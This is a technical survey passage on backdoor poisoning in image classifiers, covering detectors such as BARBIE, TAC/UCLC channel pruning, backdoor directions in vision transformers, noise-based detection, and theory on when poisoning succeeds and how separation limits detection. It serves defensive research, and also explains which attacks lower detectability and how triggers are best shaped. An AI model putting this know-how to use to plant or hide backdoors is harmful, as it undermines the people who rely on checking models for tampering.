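Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, define the relative competition score (RCS). Take one representation v_b that the network assigns to class b and another, v_k, that it assigns to class k. Then mix more and more of v_k into v_b until the prediction becomes k:

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which the network assigns (1 − β) v_b + β v_k to class k

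The score lies between 0 and 1. A high score means that v_b strongly influences the output, since it takes a large share of v_k to change the output.

With a linear prediction layer, one can work out the score by hand. Suppose v_b comes from a triggered truck, with "bird" leading "cat" by 6, and v_k comes from a clean cat, with "cat" leading "bird" by 2. In the mixture, "bird" leads by

(1 − β) × 6 − β × 2

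This reaches zero at β = 6/8 = 0.75. If the trigger gives "bird" a lead of 18, the output flips at 18/20 = 0.9. If the triggered truck only just counts as a bird, with a lead of 0.5, the output flips at 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With more than two classes, the score can be higher because a third class may win at intermediate mixtures, and k has to beat every other class.

This calculation does not use the distance between the two representations. Moving the triggered truck's representation by 100 in a direction that does not affect the class scores would leave its RCS at 0.75. The RCS also depends on how far "cat" leads for the clean cat. If it led by 6 instead of 2, the RCS would fall to 0.5 even though the triggered truck had not changed. A single value therefore means little without values for many pairs and for benign models.

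### Why some attacks raise RCS and others lower it

Zhang and colleagues first computed RCS from real images, using one benign and four backdoored VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 sets of ten images, one from each class. For the backdoored networks, they replaced the target-class image with a triggered input. In the benign network, the average scores for the two labels of interest were 0.52 and 0.44.

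| Backdoor | Representation whose hold they measured | Average RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | triggered input | 0.65 |
| Patch that works on one source class | clean image of the source class | 0.32 |
| Input-aware attack, with a different trigger for each image | triggered input | 0.17 |
| Adap-Patch | triggered input | 0.35 |

The high value for the ordinary patch fits the dominant-signal explanation of latent separation, because an oversized signal gives the target class a large lead. The input-aware attack makes a separate trigger for each image, which does not work on other images. Zhang and colleagues argue that the representation of an image with such a trigger has little influence over other representations. In the linear example, a triggered input may lie just inside the target region, so adding a small share of another class is enough to move it out. The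 same would apply to Adap-Patch, which reduces separation.

Their explanation for the source-specific patch is less convincing. They argue that the trigger easily changes representations of the source class, which could lower the score for moving from the source class to the target class. But the average includes nine scores, each between 0 and 1, so one score can change it by at most 0.11, and it fell by at least 0.12. The backdoor, or the training that implanted it, must have changed the scores for other pairs of classes too. Because there is only one network for each attack, some of the difference may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

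### How BARBIE uses RCS

BARBIE is a detector that classifies whole models as benign or backdoored. It needs no images, because it constructs its own representations. It splits the network at a middle layer, such as the 10th layer of VGG-16, and then works only with the layers after the split:

1. For each class, search for a vector that the later layers assign to that class as confidently as possible. This is the class's ordinary representation.
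2. For each class, search for a second vector that also suppresses all other classes. This is the isolated representation.
3. For every ordered pair of classes, find how much of one class's ordinary representation it takes to overturn the other's isolated representation. Ten classes give 90 RCS values.
4. Derive a set of indicators from these values and compare them with their normal range in benign models.

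The isolated representation of class k minimises

L(v, k) − α/(m − 1) × (sum of L(v, j) over all other classes j)

where L(v, k) is the loss when the label is k, m is the number of classes and α is usually 0.5. For a target class, an ordinary representation may mix features of real birds with features of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues expect the isolated one to contain more of the trigger's features. On two datasets this made a large difference: with ordinary representations alone, BARBIE found on average only 41% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 64% of the MNIST ones. On the other two it still found 92% and 99%.

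The indicators include each RCS value, the average for each class in both directions, the difference between those two averages, and statistics such as the standard deviation and skewness of all the values. Ten classes give more than 100 indicators. Zhang and colleagues used 60 benign models per dataset to find each indicator's lowest and highest values. A 61st benign model would have a 2 in 61 chance, about 3%, of falling outside the range on any one indicator, so with this many indicators false alarms are common. With the ranges unchanged, BARBIE flagged 16 to 22% of benign models.

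They therefore widen each range, and widen it more for indicators that vary more between benign models. (As printed, the formula multiplies a positive upper limit by a weight that is usually below 1, which would narrow the range. The weight is presumably meant as an addition to 1.)

The main test covered more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack on four datasets, with 200 backdoored models for each combination of attack and dataset. The table gives the range of true positive rates, the percentage of backdoored models that each detector found. FreeEagle is an earlier detector that also constructs representations without data.

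| Group of attacks | Types | BARBIE | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger works on every class | 6 | 91.4 to 100 | 23.8 to 100 |
| Trigger works on certain classes | 4 | 84.0 to 100 | 12.8 to 89.6 |
| Different trigger for each image | 2 | 99.9 to 100 | 18.0 to 98.5 |
| Clean-label or without the original data | 2 | 96.8 to 100 | 56.6 to 99.5 |

BARBIE's false positive rate was 2.29% on MNIST, 3.65% on CIFAR-10, 3.57% on ImageNette and 0.29% on traffic signs. On each dataset, the rate is the same for every attack because the boundary depends only on benign models. Zhang and colleagues chose FreeEagle's threshold with the help of known backdoored models, which BARBIE did not use, so the choice of threshold did not put FreeEagle at a disadvantage.

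A false positive rate of a few percent can still be a problem when backdoors are rare. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 models on a sharing platform had a backdoor and BARBIE found all of them, nearly four in five of the models it flagged would be benign.

BARBIE needs no data to examine a model, but it needs trustworthy benign models of the same architecture, which someone has to train. When Zhang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 models with benign models trained on pictures of clothing, the average true positive rate was 78.7% and the false positive rate was 5.7%. BARBIE is also not always the best choice for simple attacks. On CIFAR-100, it found 90.3% of models with a patch backdoor and flagged 5.3% of benign ones, while an older detector, ABS, found all the backdoored models and flagged no benign ones.

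### Is RCS hard to game?

Zhang and colleagues claim that attackers can hardly compromise RCS. They argue that any backdoor must change the output of clean inputs through small modifications, so a triggered representation should dominate clean ones. But in their own measurements, triggered inputs from the input-aware attack and Adap-Patch had unusually little influence on the output, so the argument does not hold in general. BARBIE detects these attacks because it also treats low scores as suspicious. The requirement that a trigger change the output does not rule out a backdoor whose scores fall in the normal range, between the suspiciously low and suspiciously high ones.

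The experimental evidence is stronger. BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of the models backdoored with Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend, the two attacks that Qi and colleagues built to reduce separation. Zhang and colleagues also designed two attacks against their own detector. One trains the network to give triggered inputs the same representations as clean images of the target class, and the other spreads triggered representations apart so that they are harder to reconstruct. BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of these models. Neither attack includes RCS in its training objective, so these tests do not cover an attacker who optimises against that score.

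BARBIE detected fewer models backdoored by DRUPE than by BadEncoder. Both attack image encoders, but only DRUPE is designed to reduce the sliced-Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered representations. BARBIE detected 74.4% of the DRUPE models on one dataset and 86.0% on another, compared with 97.8% and 99.0% of the BadEncoder models. Reducing this distance therefore also lowered detection by RCS, though RCS still detected most of the backdoored models.

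It is also unclear what BARBIE detects in some of these models. BARBIE uses only the layers after the split. If triggered inputs produced exactly the same vectors as clean birds at the split, the later layers could treat them as ordinary birds, and the RCS values need not be unusual. BARBIE nonetheless found nearly all the models trained to produce this match. The match may have been imperfect, or the extra training objective may have altered the later layers for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The false positive rate does not show which explanation is right, because it comes from the same benign models as in the main test. Benign models trained with a comparable extra objective would be a better control.

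In the tests on an image transformer, Zhang and colleagues placed the split just before the final classification head, so the indicators depended on the head alone. BARBIE still found 92 to 100% of the backdoored models. For a single suspect model, repeating the test at several splits would reduce the risk of missing a backdoor in the earlier layers.

### Trigger-activated change and the channel Lipschitz bound

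RCS describes whole representations, but a defender who wants to repair a model needs to know which parts of it to change. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, originally defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) used earlier as follows:

TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(T(x)) − F_k(x)‖

F_k(x) is the output of channel k, usually a grid of numbers, and T adds the trigger. Since the formula takes the length of each difference before averaging, opposite changes cannot cancel. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) averages the signed differences instead. If a trigger raises a neuron's activation by 4 on half the images and lowers it by 4 on the rest, the neuron's TAC is 4 by the first definition and 0 by the second.

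Either way, computing TAC requires the trigger, which a defender usually does not have. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a second quantity that depends only on the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For a channel, the exact constant is hard to compute, but multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound, the UCLC:

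UCLC_k = ‖w_k‖ × σ(W_1) × σ(W_2) × … × σ(W_(l−1))

Here w_k holds the weights leading into channel k of layer l, and σ(W), the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a vector. If two earlier layers stretch vectors by factors of at most 2 and 3, and w_k has a length of 0.5, the bound is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. A patch that changes an image by 2.84, the average that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, can change this channel by at most about 8.5. The actual change is usually smaller, because the layers rarely all stretch an input by their maximum.

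All channels in a layer share the factors for the earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights. Zheng and colleagues remove every channel whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. They justify this with a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, in which most channels with extremely high TAC also had an abnormally high UCLC. It is less certain that this holds for other attacks, because Iwahana and colleagues report that the substitutes for TAC in existing defences, including UCLC, often agree poorly with TAC.

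Tajalli and colleagues combine the two quantities in the TAC-UCLC Product (TUP), which uses the ratio of backdoored to benign TAC described earlier:

TUP_k = (TAC_k in the backdoored model / TAC_k in the benign model) × UCLC_k

Four invented channels show how the measures differ:

| Channel | TAC, backdoored | TAC, benign | UCLC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
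| C | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 48 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |

TAC cannot distinguish the first three channels, although the trigger affects channel A just as much in a benign model. UCLC is highest for channel D, which hardly responds to the trigger. TUP is highest for channel C, which is sensitive in general and unusually responsive to the trigger.

The ratio can also exaggerate a tiny response. For example, a channel whose TAC rises from 0.001 to 0.1 has a ratio of 100. Averaging TUP over channels can hide a large value in one channel. If one of 512 channels has a TUP of 1,000 and all others have 2, the average is only 3.9. Tajalli and colleagues observed this with DFBA, an attack that edits one channel per layer. DFBA stands out under TAC and UCLC, for which they report maximum values, but several other attacks have a higher average TUP.

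UCLC bounds how strongly a channel can respond to the input, because Zheng and colleagues' formula includes only the weights up to and including that channel. Tajalli and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers, but two channels with the same incoming weights have the same UCLC even if the next layer gives one of them a weight of zero. A high TUP therefore does not show that the channel affects the prediction.

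At the penultimate layer, an evaluator who knows the trigger can compute the effect on the output directly. If the signed TAC of neuron j is d_j, the neuron changes the lead of "bird" over "cat" by

(w_bird,j − w_cat,j) × d_j

on average. A neuron that changes by 4 contributes 2 if the difference in weights is 0.5 and nothing if both weights are equal. Adding up the contributions of all neurons gives the trigger's average effect on the lead.

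### Reconstructing the trigger's effect from clean images

Iwahana and colleagues use this link between representations and scores to estimate TAC without the trigger. For each class k, they look for the shortest vector s that would send all clean images to that class when added to their representations. If one leaves out the constants in the prediction layer, the condition is

(w_k − w_j) · (z_i + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every other class j

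For each class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so with ten classes there are nine conditions on s. A standard optimisation method can then find the shortest s that meets them.

Suppose there are only two classes, w_bird − w_cat has a length of 2, and the most confident cat image has a cat logit 6 higher than its bird logit. The shortest shift that makes the model classify every cat as a bird points along w_bird − w_cat and has a length of 6/2 = 3. Iwahana and colleagues argue that backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class towards the clean images of other classes. If this reduced the largest logit gap to 4, the required shift would be 2. They flag a class as the target if its shift is unusually short compared with those of the other classes. To repair the model, they train it to assign the shifted representations to their true classes.

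The method assumes that the trigger's real displacement is close to the shortest one that works. Iwahana and colleagues reason that triggers change images only slightly, so they must change the representation only slightly too. This does not follow, because a network can amplify a small change in pixels, and the dominant-signal explanation predicts that it will. Still, the estimated shift correlated strongly with the true TAC in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

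Even a successful estimate can reproduce only the trigger's effect on the class scores, and it misses any displacement that leaves the scores unchanged. The shortest shift is always a combination of the nine differences between weight vectors, so it lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions, while a ResNet-18 representation has 512. A clustering method may therefore still separate triggered from clean inputs when the shift is small.

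### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

TAC and UCLC are computed on convolutional channels, which standard image transformers do not have in their main layers. For transformers, Karayalçin and colleagues used the average displacement described earlier to look for a direction that carries the backdoor. They computed this displacement at every layer of 12-layer transformers, using several attacks, three datasets and poisoning rates of 1 to 10%.

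An average displacement always exists, whether or not the network uses it. For example, a trigger might brighten a corner of the image, and the network might represent this brightness in a direction that has no effect on its prediction. A probe would separate clean from triggered inputs perfectly along that direction, but this correlation would not show whether the direction had anything to do with the backdoor. An intervention can show this because it changes the representation only along that direction.

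Karayalçin and colleagues tried three interventions on 33 models whose ASR was at least 90%. Adding the displacement to clean images activated the backdoor. Without any intervention, the models classified 2.1% of triggered images correctly. Subtracting the displacement from all tokens raised this to 53.8%, and subtracting it from only the classification token raised it to 21.3%.

The third intervention changed the weights. If r is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and W is a weight matrix whose output is added to the representation, the new matrix is

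W_new = W − r rᵀ W

This removes the component along r from everything the matrix produces. If r points along the first axis and the old output was (3, 4), the new output is (0, 4). Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to the embedding layer and to the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block, so that no layer could add anything along r.

The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The small loss in clean accuracy matters because a change that damaged the whole network could also stop a backdoor from working. Afterwards, the models assigned 64.7% of triggered images to their true class. Part of the gap between this figure and clean accuracy may arise because the trigger covers or distorts some of the image.

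Removing the direction reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack except a blending attack on CIFAR-100, where it did not eliminate the backdoor. This is good evidence that most of the backdoors depended on a single direction. However, the test used only the original trigger, and other patterns may still make the network predict the target class, as Abad and colleagues found after other repairs.

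Another experiment in the same paper shows that correlation can mislead. Karayalçin and colleagues computed small perturbations to change the model's prediction for triggered images, and 20 to 50% of the images returned to their original class. In the later layers, the perturbations moved representations against the backdoor direction about as strongly in images that did not return to their original class as in those that did, so this movement did not predict which images would return.

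The interventions require the trigger, so they are useful for research but not as a defence. Karayalçin and colleagues also tested a detector that needs only the weights. It checks whether the output matrices in the first few layers align unusually well with the weight vector of one class, which would suggest a shortcut from early features to that class. The detector easily found WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. Results were borderline for SSBA, which gives each image its own faint trigger, and the detector missed patch attacks such as TrojanNN.

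### Adding noise to the activations

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random Gaussian noise after each activation function and records the predicted class, usually repeating this 1,000 times per input. The method needs neither the trigger nor a reconstructed direction. The prediction still depends mostly on the image when there is little noise, but enough noise makes it depend only on the model.

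To see why, write the vector of class scores as

scores = σu + e(x)

where σ is the strength of the noise, u depends on the random draw and the weights, and e(x) is the rest. Ren and colleagues prove that, for inputs of limited size, e(x) stays below a fixed limit C however large σ becomes. If the leading class in u is ahead by δ, it therefore wins for every input once σ exceeds 2C/δ. With C = 10 and δ = 0.5, that happens at σ = 40. Other random draws can favour other classes, so repeating the test gives a distribution of predictions that belongs to the model and not to any image.

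Ren and colleagues found that this distribution of predictions was spread over many classes in benign models, while nearly all predictions in backdoored models were for the target class. This held for five attacks and three combinations of convolutional architecture and dataset. They measured the spread by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when every prediction is the same. The backdoored models had values near 0. Strong noise in the input image also made predictions independent of the image, but did not concentrate them on the target class.

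One of the five attacks was the input-aware attack, whose triggered inputs had an average RCS of only 0.17 in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because if the target class occupies a large part of representation space, random noise will often end up there, and a trigger will need only a small shift to move an image just across the boundary. The experiments used different networks, though, so testing this explanation would require applying both measures to the same models.

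The effect was weaker in shallow convolutional networks and in an image transformer. As the noise increased, the transformer's predictions first concentrated on the target class and then spread out again, so an evaluator who tested only one strong noise level could miss the bias.

Ren and colleagues attribute the bias to the way backdoor training allocates representation space, but unequal class sizes could contribute. If an attacker relabels 2,500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes as "bird", the training set has 7,500 images labeled "bird" and about 4,700 with each other label. Training a benign model on equally unbalanced classes would show how much of the bias comes from class size alone.

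## What separation implies for implanting and detecting a backdoor

To implant a backdoor, an attacker has to make a network learn to label clean trucks as trucks but trucks with the patch as birds. If the network represents both kinds of truck alike, these rules conflict, because similar vectors need different labels. Some separation between clean and triggered trucks therefore makes implanting easier. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that only a few works have analysed this mathematically.

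### Conditions for a successful backdoor

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, where 0 is the target class. The attacker poisons each training sample with probability ρ by adding a fixed vector η to its features and labeling it 0, whatever its true class. The features can be pixels or representations.

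The model estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1. Its risk is the average loss between this estimate and the true probability, which is 0 for triggered inputs because the attacker wants class 0. Wang and colleagues call a backdoor successful if, as the number of training samples n grows,

max(risk on clean inputs, risk on triggered inputs) ≤ constant × (risk of a benign model on clean inputs)

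The constant can be any fixed number, so a backdoored model that always had ten times the risk of the benign model would count as a success. The definition concerns how fast errors shrink with more data and does not set a minimum ASR for any particular model.

The theory makes three assumptions. The density of each class never rises as one moves away from the class mean, the loss function changes smoothly, and the mixture of clean and poisoned data is no harder to learn than clean data alone. If the loss is the absolute difference between two probabilities, the upper bounds are

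risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + h) / (1 − ρ)

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + h) / ρ

R is the model's risk on the mixture it was trained on, and for many learning methods it shrinks to zero with more data. The other term, h, is the probability that a clean sample lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. If this probability differs between the two classes, h is the larger value. More data does not reduce h. The bounds also require a long trigger if η points from the target class towards the other class.

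The lower bounds have a similar form:

risk on clean inputs ≥ C₁ρg − C₂R

risk on triggered inputs ≥ C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂R

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and g is the lowest density of clean class-1 samples in a small region one trigger length from their mean. If clean samples are common there, the backdoored model has to make errors no matter how much data it has.

Whether the backdoor works therefore depends on the poisoning ratio, the trigger's length and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio on MNIST, using a faint patch as the trigger. The attack success rate was 41% with 0.1% of the samples poisoned and 92% with 1% poisoned. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% even when half the samples were poisoned, and fell to 42% when 99% were.

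### The direction and length of the shift

Suppose the features of clean trucks follow a Gaussian distribution in a plane, with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A trigger that shifts them by 2 moves them 2/3 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations if the shift is horizontal and 2/0.5 = 4 if it is vertical. These are the Mahalanobis distances between clean and triggered trucks. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier misclassifies 37% of them after the horizontal shift and 2.3% after the vertical one.

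The poisoning ratio makes the difference larger. If 5% of the trucks carry the trigger, the classifier with the fewest total errors makes almost no use of the horizontal shift, because nearly every truck it could reassign would be clean. With the vertical shift, it assigns 90% of the triggered trucks to the target class and misclassifies only 0.3% of the clean trucks. If 0.1% carry the trigger, the 90% falls to 61%.

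The upper bounds are much looser than this direct calculation. For the vertical shift, h is 0.32, so with ρ = 0.05 the bound on the risk on triggered inputs is 6.3, even though that risk can never exceed 1. The bounds are useful for comparing directions and growth rates, but they cannot predict the ASR of a particular model.

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, Wang and colleagues conclude that a trigger of given length works best along the direction in which clean data vary least, though their proof shows only that this direction gives the lowest bounds on the errors, not necessarily the lowest errors. They also find that the squared length must grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of samples, for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs to fall as fast as the benign model's error. That error falls as a power of n, while the overlap falls roughly as exp(−constant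 × length²). Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples doubles ln n and raises the required length by 41%.

If the clean data do not vary in some direction, then in theory a backdoor can succeed with any shift along it, however small. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why invisible triggers work, since natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In their own tests, though, a very small shift worked less well than a larger one. They put a patch in the corner of MNIST digits, where practically every clean image is black. With a pixel value of 1 out of 255, the ASR was 72% and clean accuracy was 82%. With a value of 30, both were 99%. To respond to the faint patch, a network must change its output steeply over a very short distance. The theory leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that the mixture of clean and backdoored data is as easy to learn as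 clean data.

The evidence on direction is weaker. In a simulation with 100 training samples, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the shift followed the direction of least variance. But that direction was also at right angles to the line between the class means, so the simulation cannot show which property mattered. Wang and colleagues also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend changed low-variance dimensions more than a patch attack did. But they divided each change by the dimension's standard deviation, which in itself enlarges changes in low-variance dimensions. They interpret the result as a sign that these three attacks are more effective than the patch attack, but Tajalli and colleagues found that the patch had a far higher attack success rate than Adap-Patch at a poisoning rate of 5%.

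Deep networks break several of the theory's assumptions. It takes the distribution of features as given, but a network learns its representations while it trains on the poisoned data. A trigger that changes the pixels only slightly can therefore move an image's representation a long way, and the attacker does not directly choose the direction. The gap between an image's clean and triggered representations also varies from image to image, whereas the theory treats it as a fixed vector. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. The input-aware attack gives each image its own trigger, and even a fixed patch moves the representations of different images by different amounts.

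The assumption about density fails for a class with several clusters. If trucks seen from the left and from the right form two clusters, a long shift could move one cluster onto the other and create more overlap than a short shift. The theory also holds the poisoning ratio fixed as n grows. Wang and colleagues leave open when a backdoor can succeed if that ratio shrinks towards zero.

### Distance from clean data and spare capacity

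In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned samples hardly changes the predictions for clean inputs, provided the two groups are far apart. They derive this hypothesis from kernel methods, which predict an input's label mainly from nearby training samples.

A Gaussian kernel gives a training sample at distance r the weight exp(−r²/2h²), where h is now the kernel's width. A poisoned sample one width from a clean input has a weight of 0.61, and one four widths away has 0.0003. The more distant sample has almost no effect on the clean input's prediction, while a triggered input close to that sample gets the sample's label. Experiments with deep networks on standard image datasets supported the hypothesis, but the kernel argument applies less directly to these networks. Their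 weights affect all inputs, so training on a distant sample can still change the predictions for clean ones.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask instead whether the classifier can fit a second rule in addition to the one for clean data. They define memorization capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that a learner can label freely while still labeling clean data correctly. This means that for every way of giving each set one of two labels, some available classifier produces those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on clean inputs with probability 1.

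For example, suppose a linear classifier separates two classes of points in a plane, and all clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis, with x₁ between 1 and 3 for the positive class and between −3 and −1 for the negative class. The rule "positive if x₁ + w·x₂ > 0" classifies them all correctly for any weight w, because x₂ is always zero. An attacker can therefore choose w to implant a backdoor. If the trigger adds 1 to x₂, a weight of 4 makes every triggered input positive, since x₁ + w·x₂ is then at least −3 + 4 = 1. If the clean inputs filled the whole plane, a different boundary would misclassify some of them, and the capacity would be zero.

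Manoj and Blum show that their kind of backdoor attack exists whenever the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero. According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), no such attack can succeed if that capacity is zero, and a capacity of k allows k different triggers at once. The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the complexity of the family of classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. In a large dataset, enough poisoned samples can therefore be a vanishingly small share of the data, the case Wang and colleagues leave open.

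The result assumes a learner that picks any classifier with no training errors. In the example, a trigger that adds only 0.01 to x₂ works only with a weight above 300. But Manoj and Blum prove that if a linear learner limits the size of its weights and enforces a margin, it cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set when the trigger is smaller than the margin of the clean data. The remaining training errors would then be a warning sign. For deep networks, memorization capacity mainly helps explain why backdoors are easy to implant, because its definition requires a search over every classifier the network could represent, while training finds only one.

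### Backdoor learning curves

A defender may also want to know how quickly a particular model would learn a backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measure this without comparing representations at all. They train a classifier with

total loss = loss on clean samples + β × loss on poisoned samples + λ × penalty on large weights

and raise β from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test inputs for each β. A steep initial fall means that the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned samples count for little. They convert the slope at β = 0 into a score between −1 and 1:

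θ = −(2/π) × arctan(dL/dβ)

L is the loss on triggered test inputs. A score near 1 means the model learns the backdoor quickly, and a score near 0 means it barely learns it. For simple convex classifiers, the evaluator can compute the slope from the influence functions described earlier instead of training a new model on poisoned data for every setting.

In tests on two-class problems with 10% of the training data poisoned, Cinà and colleagues found settings that gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. These classifiers could learn the main task but were too simple to also learn the backdoor. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings, and a larger share of poisoned samples made the curves steeper.

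The score works poorly for neural networks. When Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs, its score was 0.9955 with either 5% or 15% of the data poisoned, but the ASR rose from 42% to 88%. Across eight combinations of network, training time and poisoning ratio, the scores ranged only from 0.9955 to 0.9992, while the ASR ranged from 42% to 95%. Part of the problem is the arctangent, which turns slopes of −100 and −1,000 into 0.994 and 0.9994. Reporting the raw slope would avoid this compression, but the two slopes in the first comparison would still be nearly equal.

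### What a working backdoor must leave behind

The penalty on large weights keeps the weights small, and a network with small weights needs a larger displacement to change its output. This gives a lower limit on separation for any trigger.

Let t(z) be the probability that the layers after the representation z assign to the target class. Suppose these layers are L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving z by a distance r changes t by at most L × r. Take clean inputs from the other classes and their triggered versions, and let the trigger raise the mean target-class probability from p to q. Now pair each clean representation z with a triggered one z′, in any order. Then

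q − p = average of [t(z′) − t(z)] ≤ L × average of ‖z′ − z‖

The left side is the same for every pairing, so the inequality also holds for the pairing with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, which uses plain distances where Wasserstein-2 uses squared ones. Therefore

W₁(clean, triggered) ≥ (q − p) / L

If the trigger raises the mean probability from 0.01 to 0.99 and L is 0.5, W₁ is at least 1.96. The same lower bound applies to the average displacement in a paired comparison and to Wasserstein-2, because neither can be smaller than W₁. The bound holds even when the displacement varies, so it also covers triggers that differ from image to image.

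The limit also shows how to correct for the scale of the representations. Any rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged multiplies W₁ and divides L by the same factor, so L × W₁ stays the same. An evaluator comparing two networks could report this product along with W₁.

The limit is often far below the true distance. With two classes whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, a softmax output (which turns scores into probabilities) has an L of 0.5. Raising one class's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for a single input takes a shift of at least 4.6, more than twice the limit, because the output is most sensitive near the boundary between the classes and less sensitive elsewhere. The limit is weaker at earlier layers. If each of ten later layers can double a distance, L can be as high as 512, and the limit falls to about 0.002.

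A single value of L also does not show how steepness differs between regions. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) presents evidence that a backdoor makes the network's decision function smoother around triggered inputs. The value of L for the whole space may therefore come from a steep region that contains no triggered inputs, which would leave the limit correct but less informative.

The closest published result is a theorem in *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) for defences that alter an image before it enters the network. It bounds the average change in the output by a multiple of the Wasserstein-1 distance between the representations before and after the alteration. As printed, this bound cannot hold in general. If a dataset consists of one bird image and one truck image, and the alteration swaps them, the set of representations stays the same and the distance is zero, but both predictions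 change. The limit derived above avoids this problem because it concerns only the average target-class probability, which a swap does not change.

### Triggered inputs among clean target-class inputs

Most detectors compare poisoned or triggered inputs with clean inputs of the target class, and the argument gives no lower limit on that separation. Suppose clean birds, the target class, have representations of −1, 0 and 1, and clean trucks have 9, 10 and 11. A trigger that subtracts 10 from every truck's representation puts the triggered trucks at −1, 0 and 1 as well. The distance between clean and triggered trucks is 10, but the distance between triggered trucks and clean birds is zero. The network classifies the triggered trucks as birds exactly as often as it does the clean birds.

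If the trigger moved the trucks by −20 instead, they would be at −11, −10 and −9. A network that classifies everything below 5 as a bird would give the same output, but the triggered trucks would lie 10 away from the clean birds. The output alone does not determine how far the triggered trucks lie from the clean birds. The counterexample by Qi and colleagues shows that a backdoor can work without same-label separation.

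The proof by Wang and colleagues contains the same asymmetry. At a point x, poisoned samples change the ideal prediction for clean inputs by

(share of clean samples at x that belong to class 1) × (share of all training samples at x that are poisoned)

Where all the clean samples belong to the target class, the first share is zero, and poisoned samples can lie among them without conflict because the labels agree. The published upper bound replaces this product with the tails of both classes, which hides the difference. Wang and colleagues' proof depends on separation from clean data with other labels, though the conclusion of their 2023 preprint names separation from clean data in general as the key to a successful backdoor.

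A backdoor must separate triggered trucks from clean trucks, but a defender needs the trigger to measure that separation directly. The defender can instead look for separation between samples with the same label in a poisoned class, although a backdoor may work without it.

### From separation to detection

A Wasserstein distance shows how far apart two groups are, but detection depends on how much they overlap. The total variation distance measures this:

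TV(P, B) = largest possible value of P(A) − B(A), over all sets A of representations

P(A) and B(A) are the shares of poisoned and clean samples that lie in A, so a detector that flags every input in A has a true positive rate of P(A) and a false positive rate of B(A). The true positive rate of any detector that uses only these representations can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of clean samples finds at most 21% of poisoned ones.

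The data-processing inequality adds that no further computation can increase TV. If h is any function of the representation, then

TV(h(P), h(B)) ≤ TV(P, B)

Any rule that uses h(z) is also a rule that uses z, so TV(P, B) already covers it. The predicted class is one such function of z. If a network assigns 99% of triggered trucks but only 1% of clean trucks to "bird", the TV between their representations must be at least 0.98. This lower bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. For triggered trucks and clean birds, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04 if the network classifies 95% of clean birds correctly.

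The inequality also applies from layer to layer. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so TV between triggered trucks and clean birds cannot increase with depth. At the input it is close to its maximum of 1, because a truck with a patch still looks like a truck. If the two groups have the same distribution at the last hidden layer, no detector that uses only that layer can beat chance, but one that uses an earlier layer may still tell them apart.

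This is consistent with the results for BERT, where one detector worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 1 for most of the attacks. TV measures how well the best possible rule can separate backdoored from clean inputs, and a simple detector may not match that rule until later layers have rearranged the data. For the same reason, a low silhouette score or a failed linear probe does not show that TV is low.

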